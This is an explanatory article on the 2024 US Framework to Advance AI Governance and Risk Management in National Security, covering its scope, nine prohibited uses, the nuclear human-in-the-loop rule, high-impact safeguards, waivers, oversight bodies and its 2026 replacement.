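# The 2024 US Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security

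## What the framework was and which AI systems it governed

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* was a twelve-page set of rules for how US military, intelligence and other security agencies could use artificial intelligence (AI). President Biden's White House published it on 24 October 2024. It banned nine kinds of use, allowed a larger group of "high-impact" uses only with safeguards, and required agencies to put named officials in charge and keep an inventory. The rules no longer apply. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a replacement, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden memorandum that the framework was based on, along with "associated guidance".

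### Where the framework came from

Biden started the process a year earlier with Executive Order 14110, his general order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023. In section 4.8, he gave his national security adviser and his deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to draft a national security memorandum, a written presidential instruction to the agencies that handle defense, intelligence and foreign affairs (Federal Register, 2023). The memorandum had to cover AI in "national security systems" (a legal term, explained below) and other AI used for military and intelligence purposes. It also had to set out risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of US persons and, "in appropriate contexts", of other people.

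The 270-day period ended in late July 2024, and Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, on 24 October. Section 4.2 ordered a separate document on governance and risk and set its title and minimum contents. These included a Chief AI Officer and a governance board in each agency, guidance on forbidden activities, guidance on high-impact activities and their safeguards, a yearly inventory, a waiver process and protection for whistleblowers. The framework came out the same day and filled in that outline. Its main addition was the lists of prohibited and high-impact activities, since section 4.2 had called for a set of prohibited activities without naming any. Biden also gave department heads 180 days to issue their own guidance under the framework to their bureaus and commands.

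Much of the rest of NSM-25 was about keeping the US ahead in AI. Biden told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to help bring foreign AI specialists into the country, and he ordered a review of intelligence priorities to help spy agencies spot foreign threats to the US AI industry. He made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the main contact for companies willing to have their models tested, and asked it to try to test at least two leading models before their release. The National Security Agency and the Energy Department were to build classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with nuclear and radiological weapons. Other sections covered procurement and diplomacy, and a classified annex dealt with countering adversaries' use of AI, among other matters.

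Jake Sullivan, the Assistant to the President for National Security Affairs (APNSA, usually called the national security adviser), presented the package that day at the National Defense University in Washington. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) mainly argued that the framework would speed up adoption. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he told the officers, because people who doubt that a system is safe and reliable are slow to experiment with it and adopt it. He thought the United States could not risk the delay, since a rival with worse models could still gain the advantage by using them sooner. Rules would remove some of the doubt, he argued, much as safety standards let early trains run faster. He also promised regular updates, since unforeseen capabilities or legal problems might arise.

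The railroad comparison is almost the only evidence Sullivan offered, and it fits some parts of the framework better than others. A ban on a named use tells an officer what he may not do, but the framework also contains many duties like ensuring "appropriate" human oversight, which leave him to work out what is appropriate. When Trump replaced the policy, he took the opposite view of its effect, blaming previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed adoption.

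### Which systems counted

The framework governed AI that worked as a component of a national security system. For the meaning of that term its drafters relied on an act of Congress, which sits in the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents* title at 44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6). A national security system is an information system, telecommunications included, that an agency uses or operates, or that a contractor or other organization uses or operates for it, and whose function, operation or use

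- involves intelligence activities;
- involves code-making or code-breaking related to national security;
- involves command and control of military forces;
- involves equipment that is an integral part of a weapon; or
- is critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions.

A system also qualifies, whatever its function, if procedures for classified information protect it at all times. Congress excluded routine business software, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management, but this exclusion applies only to the last item on the list. Payroll software on an ordinary Pentagon network is therefore outside the definition, though the same software would seem to be covered if it ran on a network that is classified at all times.

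Shalanda Young, director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, had already issued rules for ordinary federal AI systems on 28 March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memorandum usually called M-24-10. It excluded AI "being used as a component of a National Security System" and referred in a footnote to the forthcoming presidential memorandum. The framework covered the AI that M-24-10 excluded, so that every federal use of AI would fall under one document or the other. Biden asked for the two to be as consistent as possible.

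Which rules applied depended on the AI system, so a single department could have to follow both the framework and M-24-10. If the Defense Department had installed the same language model on two networks, M-24-10 would have governed the copy staff used to draft job advertisements on an unclassified office network. The framework, with its own bans and safeguards, would have governed the copy on a classified network, where analysts used it to summarize intercepted calls.

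AI in classified White House systems appears to have come under neither the framework nor Young's memorandum, although the framework stated that one or the other governed all federal use. NSM-25's definition of "covered agencies" leaves out the Executive Office of the President, the group of White House bodies that includes the National Security Council staff. Young's memorandum covered the Executive Office but not its national security systems.

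A footnote to the framework lists the department heads who had to carry it out: the Secretaries of Defense, Homeland Security, Energy, State, the Treasury and Commerce, the Attorney General, and the Director of National Intelligence, who acted for the 18 elements of the intelligence community. The head of any other agency with AI in a national security system was also included. The rules covered both new AI and AI already in service, whether the government had built or bought the system.

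The framework has four "pillars". The first lists prohibited uses, high-impact uses, and uses that affect federal employees and service members. The second sets out the minimum practices that agencies had to follow before and during a high-impact use, and the conditions under which a Chief AI Officer could waive them. The third required agencies to inventory their high-impact uses every year, revise their data policies, and appoint officials and set up boards to oversee AI. The fourth covers training, accountability for misuse, and protection for staff who report problems.

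### What the framework left out

Within a national security system, the rules applied only to the functions that used or relied on AI. For example, if a database of satellite images had an AI tool that flagged military vehicles, the agency had to determine whether the tool was high-impact and, if so, assess and test it. It did not have to do the same for the storage, the log-in page or the map display. Young had set the same limit for civilian systems. This limit avoids unnecessary paperwork, but someone has to decide where the AI function ends, which is harder when one general-purpose model serves many parts of a system.

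A further footnote took six activities out of the framework altogether:

- writing regulations or policy about how people outside the agency use AI;
- evaluating an AI product because its provider is the target, or possible target, of a regulatory, law enforcement or national security action;
- developing tests and standards for the public or for the government as a whole;
- basic and applied research, unless its purpose is to develop a particular AI application within the agency;
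- evaluating a vendor or product that the agency does not otherwise use, solely to decide whether to acquire it;
- using AI under controlled conditions to carry out the testing that the framework itself required.

The first four exclusions come almost word for word from M-24-10. Young explained the second with an example that also applies to the framework. An AI tool is out of scope when officials examine it to find out whether it breaks the law, but in scope when they use it to investigate someone else. M-24-10 had exempted the last two only from the minimum practices, while the framework excludes them entirely. Agencies had to test a high-impact system before using it, so they could never have started if testing had counted as use. A buyer also needs to try a product before knowing enough about it to complete a risk assessment. The research exclusion has the least clear boundary, because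 a security agency rarely pays for applied research without some application in mind.

Weapons went to a different rulebook. The framework has a single sentence on them, which assigns AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, first issued that directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the version in force in 2024 was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires realistic testing, and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard than having a person approve each strike. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself once somebody has activated it also needs the approval of three senior officials before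 formal development and again before fielding, unless it belongs to an exempt class, such as human-supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a base. (The deputy secretary may waive this review in cases of urgent military need, and Trump's 2026 memorandum ordered an update of the whole directive.)

The framework referred autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09, which binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objected that the directive does not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been active in armed drone operations abroad. The agency would therefore have had no duty to follow the directive if it had fielded an autonomous weapon.

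It is also unclear how much the sentence on weapons excluded from the framework. The sentence comes at the end of the list of high-impact uses, and the footnote of exclusions does not mention weapons, so the more natural reading is that it exempted weapons from the high-impact safeguards but not from the nine bans. One of those bans restricts the use of AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, and it would be odd if that restriction lapsed whenever the estimating software was part of the weapon. Under the text, a Pentagon lawyer could still have argued that only the directive governed weapons. The division between the two documents is clearer for cyber weapons. The directive excludes autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, while the framework treats some malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight as a high-impact use.

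### Legal force

The framework was presidential policy that Congress never voted on. It bound the agencies because they answer to the president, but it gave nobody outside the government a right to enforce it. Both the framework and NSM-25 contain the standard clause stating that the document creates no right or benefit "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States, its agencies or its staff.

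The clause mattered most to the people the safeguards were meant to protect. For example, using AI to identify a traveler as a suspected terrorist was a high-impact use, so the agency had to test the system first and check it for bias. If the agency skipped both steps and the system wrongly flagged him, the traveler could complain to its civil liberties officer, but he could sue only under the Constitution or a statute, not for a breach of the framework. Several of the bans overlapped with such law, since they forbade agencies to use AI to "unlawfully" burden free speech or disadvantage people by race or religion, and people kept any remedies that law already provided. The safeguards mostly lacked this overlap with other law.

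Amendments to the framework were also an internal matter and went through the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, a body of second-ranking officials from the main security departments. Young had published a draft of M-24-10 in November 2023 and answered public comments on it. The framework had no comparable step for amendments, although NSM-25 required periodic review and, as far as feasible, publication. Department heads could add to the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses on their own authority, but the framework gave them no power to remove anything.

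A later president could cancel all of it with a signature. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. NSM-25, which that order had called for, was a separate instrument and stayed in force for more than sixteen months after the rescission. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) pointed out soon after the release that most of the memorandum's deadlines would fall after Biden left office. The departments had until 22 April 2025, three months into Trump's term, to issue their own guidance and begin following the minimum practices.

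## The prohibited uses and the nuclear rule

The framework barred agencies from using AI in ways that broke domestic or international law or posed "unacceptable levels of risk". It also banned the use of AI with any of nine specific intents or purposes.

- profile, target or track people based solely on their exercise of rights that US law protects, such as free expression and assembly;
- unlawfully suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer;
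- unlawfully disadvantage someone because of race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, disability, sex, gender, gender identity or sexual orientation;
- detect or infer a person's emotional state from data about that person, except for "a lawful and justified reason";
- infer a person's religion, race, ethnicity, politics, disability, gender identity or sexual orientation from biometric data alone (measurements of the body, such as a face scan);
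- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before an attack, without rigorous testing of the system and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status or entry into the United States;
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output, without a warning that lets readers recognize this;
- remove a human "in the loop" from critical actions surrounding a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

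### How much the bans added to existing law

The bans on "unlawfully" burdening free speech and "unlawfully" disadvantaging people because of their race covered only conduct that was already illegal. The ban on tracking people for exercising their rights also overlapped with the Constitution, but it was a little stronger because it lacked the word "unlawfully". For example, an agency that used AI to follow people only because they had joined a public march could not have defended itself by arguing that filming a march is usually legal.

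Another three bans applied only if the agency failed to meet a condition. A targeting team could let software count the people near a building and predict how many a bomb would kill, provided that the agency had tested the software throughout its life and that trained staff oversaw the estimates. This reads like one of the safeguards for high-impact uses, but its place among the bans made it stricter. A Chief AI Officer could waive a safeguard, and the framework had no waiver for a ban. For AI-only intelligence reports, a clear warning to the reader was enough. (These reports were also on the high-impact list, as was AI that determines immigration status.)

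The ban on reading emotions had the widest exception, which allowed it for a lawful and justified reason. The Framework gave one example, supporting the health of government personnel who consent, but introduced it with "such as", which left room for other reasons. An interrogator who wanted software to detect fear in a detainee's voice could have argued that the questioning was lawful and that preventing an attack justified it.

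The remaining three were close to absolute bans, since no test result or warning label would have made the use acceptable. But the immigration ban covered only the final decision, so software could recommend refusing an asylum claim as long as an officer decided. The wording would have allowed an officer to approve two hundred such recommendations a day, though that might have defeated the ban's purpose.

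Civil-society groups had asked for broader limits in a letter that the Brennan Center (2024), a legal policy institute, published three months before the framework. They called on the government to ban or heavily restrict a long list of uses, including biometric surveillance, emotion recognition, predictive policing, social media monitoring and the selection of targets for attack. The framework banned emotion recognition, with an exception. It classified real-time biometric tracking as a high-impact use, which the groups might have accepted if the safeguards were heavy enough. On targeting, it banned only casualty estimates that lacked testing or supervision.

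### What the wording let through

All nine bans depended on "intent or purpose", so they did not cover unintended harm. For example, an agency might have used a system that scored employees with security clearances as possible insider threats, partly from their travel and their relatives abroad, and that flagged naturalized citizens five times as often as other people. If the agency wanted to find spies and did not intend to disadvantage anyone by national origin, the ban would not have applied. The agency would still have had to look for such disparities, because classifying people as insider threats was a high-impact use. If it found them and kept using the system, its defense would have been weaker, but knowing about the disparities would still not have been the same as intending them.

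The word "solely" did the most to narrow the ban on tracking. If the FBI had used AI on a classified system to track everyone who attended a protest outside an embassy, the ban would have applied, because attendance was the only ground. If it had tracked only the protesters who had also traveled abroad in the past year, the tracking would no longer have rested solely on the protest, even though foreign travel is common and weak evidence of anything. A lawyer might have argued that the travel was a pretext and the protest still the real ground, but the text did not require that reading, or require the added factor to be relevant. The same word weakened the ban on biometric inference, which covered software that guessed a man's religion from his face alone but not software that also used his surname.

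Because of the word "unlawfully," the ban did not cover burdens on speech that the law allows. Former intelligence officers, for example, must submit their manuscripts for government review before publication, and in 1980 the Supreme Court enforced an agreement requiring this against a former CIA officer. If the CIA had used AI to choose which passages to delete, the software might have cut far more than human reviewers did, but the ban would not have applied as long as each cut was lawful. These bans also gave little protection to foreigners abroad, because they generally have no rights under the US Constitution.

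Faiza Patel, who directs the Brennan Center's national security program, raised the objection to "solely" in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a collection of expert reactions. She called most of the bans "very narrowly scoped" and said agencies can typically find some factor besides speech for targeting a person. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology complained that the rules relied too much on agencies to police themselves, as Miller (2024) reported in *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*. This matters for the wording because applying "intent" or "solely" requires knowing an agency's reasons, which few outsiders learn in classified work. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, noted in the same collection that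 NSM-25 did not require agencies to report anything to Congress.

A good reply to Patel is that a ban without a waiver has to be narrow. If the drafters had deleted "solely", an agency could not have used AI to track a man partly because of his speeches at rallies, even if he had also bought explosives. Mixed cases like his went on the high-impact list instead. Patel found the rules for that list more interesting than the bans, since they covered facial recognition and social media monitoring that took place in the United States or affected US persons. But her objection still partly holds, because the drafters could have written "mainly", which would have protected the protester with the foreign trip and still allowed agencies to track the man with the explosives.

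Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked in Biden's science office, was more favorable. He noticed the exception for emotion detection but thought it a positive sign that the framework listed prohibited uses at all. He also judged that the documents protected people more than strictly required.

A contributor to the R Street Institute's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI* warned against restricting American efforts too far, since China and other competitors would not respect US limits. The nine bans seem unlikely to have hurt the United States in such a competition. Two banned only what was already illegal, and agencies could satisfy three others by testing, supervising, labeling or giving a good reason. Like Sullivan, a senior official quoted by Axios argued that clear rules encourage adoption. That argument applies well to the immigration ban but poorly to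 the one on emotion detection, because an officer still had to guess what counted as a justified reason.

### The nuclear rule

The idea behind the nuclear ban was older than the framework. In early 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The United States, Britain and France went further in August 2022, promising in a paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to keep humans in control of the actions that inform and carry out a decision on nuclear use. Two months later Biden's Nuclear Posture Review, the public statement of US nuclear policy, promised that a human would stay "in the loop" for "all actions critical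 to informing and executing" a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use.

The framework reuses that sentence but turns it from a statement of policy into a prohibition on agencies. It drops the word "all", and where the Review promised to "maintain" a human, it forbids agencies to use AI to "remove" one. The change of verb matters for steps that computers already perform, such as turning raw satellite signals into missile tracks. If AI replaced the existing software, it would remove nobody, so the ban would not apply, but the Review's promise could still require a human at that step.

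Neither document defined "in the loop". The Arms Control Association cites a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a human is in the loop if a weapon needs an operator to select specific targets and authorize the attack. If the operator can only step in to stop the weapon, the human is "on the loop". This distinction suits an armed drone, but not a radar or a planning tool, which does not attack anything. Such tools do much of the work of "informing" a president.

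In early warning, satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, radars track the missiles, and officers assess whether the attack is real. If AI merged the satellite and radar data into a single probability that an attack is under way, that output would be critical to the President's decision. The rule allowed such software if officers still assessed the warning, but it forbade an agency to send the result straight to the President in order to cut the officers out. The difficult case is an officer who sees only the final probability and has two minutes to confirm it. A human is in the loop, but she has no independent basis for disagreeing. The rule did not require the agency to show her the underlying data or give her more time.

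The President chooses from plans that military staff have prepared, so using AI to draft strike options is also part of "informing" the decision. If planners check every option before the President sees it, the agency has kept a human in the loop. The planners can catch mistakes in the options they see, but they may never learn that the software discarded a smaller strike, or a plan to wait, and so narrowed the President's choices. Drafting also may not always count as "critical". The argument that it does is stronger for options that software writes during a crisis than for plans that staff have reviewed for years.

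Transmitting an order is part of "executing" a decision. Once the President has decided, officers send a coded order, and crews check that it is genuine before launching. Using AI to pick the best surviving radio link for the message would probably have been allowed, because a machine can route a message without taking a decision away from anyone. Letting AI check the order in place of the crew and then launch the missiles would have broken the rule. The rule also covered decisions to stop, so an agency could not have automated a cease-fire order in that way either.

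Read literally, the rule protected the human role before and after a decision "by the President", but it did not state that the President, or any human, had to make the decision. The drafters presumably took that for granted.

### Section 1638 and the 2026 Senate bill

Two months after the framework came out, Congress put a narrower rule into law in the annual defense policy act, the National Defense Authorization Act (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). The section makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". Congress named three safeguards: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. A positive action is something a person must do before a launch can proceed, such as turning a key.

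The section omits the word "informing," so its requirement of human action covers only one of the three cases above, the transmission of an order. Congress probably meant to leave the other two out, because elsewhere in the section it welcomed AI as a way to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient, while urging "particular care" about the risks. The section is also weaker in form, since it uses "should not" instead of a prohibition and sets no penalty. It is broader than the framework in one respect, because it covers threats to the safeguards even when no human is removed from the process, such as a flaw in AI software that lets an intruder forge a launch order.

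Section 1638 outlasted the framework because it is a statute, which only Congress can repeal. The legal website CustomsMobile reproduces the policy as a note to 10 U.S.C. 491, with its enactment date of 23 December 2024. The other half of the nuclear rule survived in a weaker form, as a declaration to other governments that a president can change at will. According to the Arms Control Association, the Trump administration stated in a May 2026 report for the NPT conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the President's decisions.

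Some senators want a firmer rule. On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defense policy act for fiscal year 2027 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", a ban that members of both parties had sought in 2023. Because the ban applies to the decision itself, it would close the gap in the framework's wording. It would do little about AI's role in early warning or strike options, as long as a human made the final choice. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which would have come closer to addressing strike options.

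The nuclear ban had not become law by mid-October. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills on 15 October, when the full House had passed its version and the Senate's was still the committee draft. Liang described the House's June committee text as sparer and more deferential to the Pentagon, and thought it uncertain whether the Senate rules would become law.

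### Statements with China

Biden also sought international agreement on the principle. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, officials adopted a non-binding declaration that repeated the language about human control over actions "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China attended but did not sign. On 16 November, Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Honolulu Star-Advertiser carried the White House statement and reported that China's official summary echoed it.

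The Lima wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which may have made it easier for China to accept than the Seoul text. Both governments could keep this promise and still let AI produce the warnings and write the options. The agreement also had no means of verification. It did not respond to an immediate danger, since neither side feared that the other was about to hand its weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). In the same article, Jake Sullivan presented the agreement as evidence that the two rivals could manage risks together.

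Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described is broader than the Lima statement because it covers conventional war, but it is also looser because being "involved" could mean much less than having control. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the reported remarks, although any nuclear strike would surely be a major operation.

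The Shenzhen understanding is also less clear. Biden's White House published the Lima wording in a statement, whereas Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in remarks to CNBC. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

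## High-impact uses, safeguards and oversight

The framework's nine bans covered a narrow set of uses. It classed a much wider set as "high-impact", and agencies could proceed with these if they followed a list of safeguards and reported them to the White House.

### What counted as high-impact

The Framework treated a use of AI as high-impact if the output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, democratic values, international norms, or people's safety, privacy, civil liberties, and human and civil rights. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this test. A decision can have more than one principal basis, so the AI's output did not have to be the only one, but a minor contribution did not count. If soldiers detained a man mainly because of a machine translation of his phone calls, that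 use of AI would have been high-impact. It probably would not have been if they had already found his fingerprints on a bomb and used the translation only to confirm his nickname.

The framework also presumed a use to be high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of any of seven activities:

- tracking or identifying people in real time, based solely on biometrics, for military or law enforcement action;
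- classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, an insider threat or another national security threat, to inform decisions that could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status, entry into the country or constitutional rights;
- determining someone's immigration classification or admission to the United States;
- activities on M-24-10's own list of risky uses, if they took place in the United States, affected US persons or had a bearing on immigration;
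- designing, developing, testing, managing or decommissioning sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials or systems that were at risk of being "unintentionally weaponizable";
- operating malicious software that lets AI write or rewrite code without human oversight, in a way that risks unintended behavior, spread of the software by itself, or damage to critical infrastructure;
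- using AI as the sole means of producing and distributing finished intelligence analysis.

The presumption had a lower threshold than the general test, because AI can significantly influence an outcome without being a principal basis for it. But the framework did not explain how an agency could rebut the presumption, or who would decide whether it had.

The word "solely" also limits the first presumption, though it left a smaller gap here than in the bans. The presumption covered a camera network that soldiers abroad used to identify foreign suspects by their faces alone, but not one that also used the location of the suspects' phones. Inside the United States, the combined network would still have been presumed high-impact because M-24-10's list includes facial recognition. Even abroad, the general test would have covered it if the soldiers detained people mainly because of its matches.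 Software that monitored the social media of Egyptians in Cairo was not presumed high-impact, because M-24-10's list applied only where there was a link to the United States or to immigration, but it could still meet the general test if it posed a risk to "human rights".

The seven activities presumed to be high-impact do not include choosing targets for attack. The day before the release, a reporter asked officials about Maven, a Pentagon program whose AI was already supporting strikes in the Middle East. According to the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), they referred her to the framework, Directive 3000.09 and an international declaration on military AI. The general test seems to cover software that recommends targets, since a commander may rely mainly on its output when deciding whom to kill, but without a presumption the Pentagon would have had to reach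 that conclusion itself.

### The line between a high-impact use and a ban

The framework classified AI that significantly influenced an immigration decision as high-impact and banned AI from making the final determination. The ban required only that an officer take the last step, so it did little to stop officers from approving AI recommendations without reading them.

The safeguards required agencies to guard against overreliance on AI and to ensure appropriate human consideration, which was supposed to stop officers from approving whatever the software recommended. The immigration ban therefore depended on the safeguards for much of its practical effect. But a Chief AI Officer could waive them, and an agency might then have allowed this practice while technically complying with the ban.

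The framework allowed an intelligence report based solely on AI output only if it carried a warning label. If the report was finished analysis, the agency also had to assess and test the AI system that wrote it. An analyst who rewrote the opening paragraph might have taken the report outside both rules, because AI would no longer have been its only source. The general test for high-impact uses would then have applied only if the report was a principal basis for a risky decision.

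### Uses that affected federal staff

The framework had a separate category for AI that affected service members, civilian employees and people with a job offer from an agency. The law firm Covington described this category as new. Its threshold was lower than the one for high-impact uses, because the AI's output only had to be "a significant basis" for a decision with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on the person. The framework presumed that the category covered AI used to decide hiring, pay, promotion, demotion or dismissal, or to determine job performance or medical diagnoses.

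For AI uses affecting federal personnel, agencies had to follow all the high-impact safeguards plus four more. Where appropriate, they had to consult the workforce, notify people and obtain their consent. They also had to tell a person when AI had informed an adverse decision about them, such as the loss of access to classified information. If the person disputed the decision, the agency had to offer timely human review and a possible remedy where practicable.

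The framework did not give members of the public the same rights as agency personnel. If software wrongly flagged a National Security Agency analyst as an insider threat and she lost her clearance, the agency had to tell her that AI was involved, as far as other law allowed. It did not have to tell a foreign engineer whom similar software flagged as a terrorist. In Just Security's collection, Patrick Toomey, deputy director of the American Civil Liberties Union's National Security Project, called the lack of notice and redress for individuals "a huge hole" and noted that the civilian rules provided for both.

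### The safeguards applied to a visa tool

Suppose the State Department wanted software on a classified network that compared visa applications with intelligence records and flagged possible security threats. The ban on AI making final immigration decisions would not apply, because a consular officer would still decide each case. The tool would be high-impact, because it would classify people as threats and influence whether they could enter the country. From 22 April 2025, the department would have had to follow the minimum practices before using it. Tools already in use had to comply by the same date.

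The department first had to write a risk and impact assessment. It had to state the tool's purpose and expected benefit, and show that AI suited the task better than alternatives such as matching names against a watchlist. It also had to describe the risks and how the tool might fail.

The department next had to weigh the tool's benefits against its risks. A hypothetical tool might screen a million applicants a year, of whom 100 are real threats. If it flags 90 of the 100 and 1% of everyone else, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The benefit may well be worth the delay to innocent people if officers respond to a flag by looking more closely, but if they refuse everyone flagged, the department would turn away more than a hundred harmless applicants for every threat it stopped. The framework stated that agencies "should not" use AI whose benefits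 did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, but it left the weighing to them.

The department then had to check where the data came from, whether they were relevant and reliable, and whether they covered the range of cases the tool would be used on. If a vendor would not hand over its training data, the department had to obtain an adequate description. It also had to document how it would measure and limit errors. This is especially hard for visas, because a tool trained on past refusals learns to predict whom officers suspected rather than who was dangerous, and the department rarely finds out whether an applicant it refused was a threat. Many of the tool's mistakes would therefore never show up in the records.

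The framework required testing in a realistic context and encouraged small pilots first. For example, the department might have run the tool at three consulates for six months without showing its flags to the officers, then compared the flags with the officers' decisions. A reviewer who had not helped develop the tool also had to evaluate it, "to the extent practicable", and give the results to the department's AI governance board. This reviewer could work for the same department.

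The bias check required the department to assess whether the tool's accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups, and to mitigate factors that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If the tool wrongly flagged 4% of Pakistani applicants but 0.5% of others, the department would have had to respond, perhaps by retraining the tool or requiring a second officer to review those flags. The framework set no limit on how large the accuracy gap could be.

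Consular officers needed training on the tool's limits and likely failures. In this example, the most useful lesson would be that more than 99 flags in 100 are wrong. The department also had to name who was accountable for decisions and set up a way to refer difficult cases to senior officials. After launch, it had to keep monitoring and testing the tool, share the results with the officers who used it, and hold periodic human reviews. These checks would matter if, for example, a war sent many refugees to consulates and the applicants no longer resembled the people in the training data.

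### Waivers

A Chief AI Officer could waive one or more of these practices for a specific system. He first had to consult privacy and civil liberties officers or other relevant officials, and to determine in writing that following the practice would do one of three things:

- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety;
- create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical agency operations;
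- cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security.

The privacy ground for a waiver makes some sense. To test the visa tool for ethnic bias, the department might have had to record every applicant's ethnicity, creating a sensitive new database. The impediment ground was the easiest to stretch, because an agency under pressure may regard any delay as unacceptable. In the same collection, Ashley Deeks, who did not yet have the framework's details, urged its drafters to set a high bar for waivers and to send high-impact operations through a review led by the National Security Council. The final text left both decisions to the individual agency.

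A waiver lasted at most a year, but the Chief AI Officer could renew it any number of times. The officer could not delegate the power to grant waivers. The officer had to report each waiver's scope, justification and evidence to agency leadership immediately, and to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. The officer also had to review every waiver annually and reassess it if the conditions of use changed significantly.

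### Officers, boards and reports

Each agency had 60 days, until 23 December 2024, to appoint a Chief AI Officer and set up an AI governance board, unless it already had them. The board included senior officials for technology, cybersecurity, data, privacy, purchasing, budget, law and the agency's main mission. The Chief AI Officer or a designee chaired it.

The framework gave the Chief AI Officer several roles that could conflict. The officer had to promote AI and remove barriers to its use, but also make sure that the agency followed the rules, and was named as a possible independent reviewer. In the visa example, the same official could have pushed for the tool, reviewed it, chaired the board that received the review, and waived the bias check. The main safeguards against this were the three-day report to the White House and the privacy officer, whom the Chief AI Officer would normally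 have consulted.

Agencies also had to designate oversight officials who reported directly to the agency head or principal deputy. Their suggested duties included investigating complaints, including anonymous ones, and recording incidents of misuse. Agencies had to update their whistleblower protections so that staff who used AI for military or intelligence purposes could report harm to civil liberties, privacy or safety. The framework's reporting channels led to officials inside the government.

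Each agency had to compile an annual inventory of its high-impact uses, including the purpose, benefits and risks of each, and send it to the national security adviser. FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. 'squandering' its lead* noted that, unlike civilian agencies, these agencies did not have to publish their inventories.

| Information | Who received it inside government | Publication |
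|---|---|---|
| Prohibited and high-impact categories that a department added | National security adviser | Required, with classified annexes where needed |
| Department guidance | National security adviser, before release | As far as "feasible and appropriate" |
| Number of waivers, total and active | Agency leaders | Required every year |
| Reasons for each waiver | Agency leaders and national security adviser | Only through privacy officers' annual reports, subject to secrecy |
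| Inventory of high-impact uses | National security adviser | Not required |
| Independent evaluations | AI governance board | Not required |
| Annual report on AI oversight | Agency head | As far as secrecy and the law allowed |

The framework required privacy officers to describe all waivers in the reports they already made under a 2007 law, which go to congressional committees. Congress could therefore have learned why an agency had waived a safeguard, though the framework gave it no right to the inventory. This qualifies Deeks's complaint that NSM-25 required no reporting to Congress.

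### Evidence that agencies complied

The appointments are the easiest part to confirm, but they are weak evidence of the framework's influence because many came before it. In March 2024, Young had already ordered agencies covered by M-24-10 to name Chief AI Officers within 60 days. That April, John Beieler confirmed that he held the post at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI's John Beieler Assumes Chief AI Officer Role*, and he already led a council drawn from the 18 intelligence elements. A statute also requires each element to have such an officer, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Title 50 War and National Defense*.

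John Turner, a policy official in the Pentagon's AI office, told DefenseScoop that the department held its first planning meeting five days after the release (*How DOD will help agencies comply with the White House's new rules*, 2024). He counted 66 actions to carry out from the memorandum, the framework and the classified annex, and thought that AI now had more attention from leaders and more resources.

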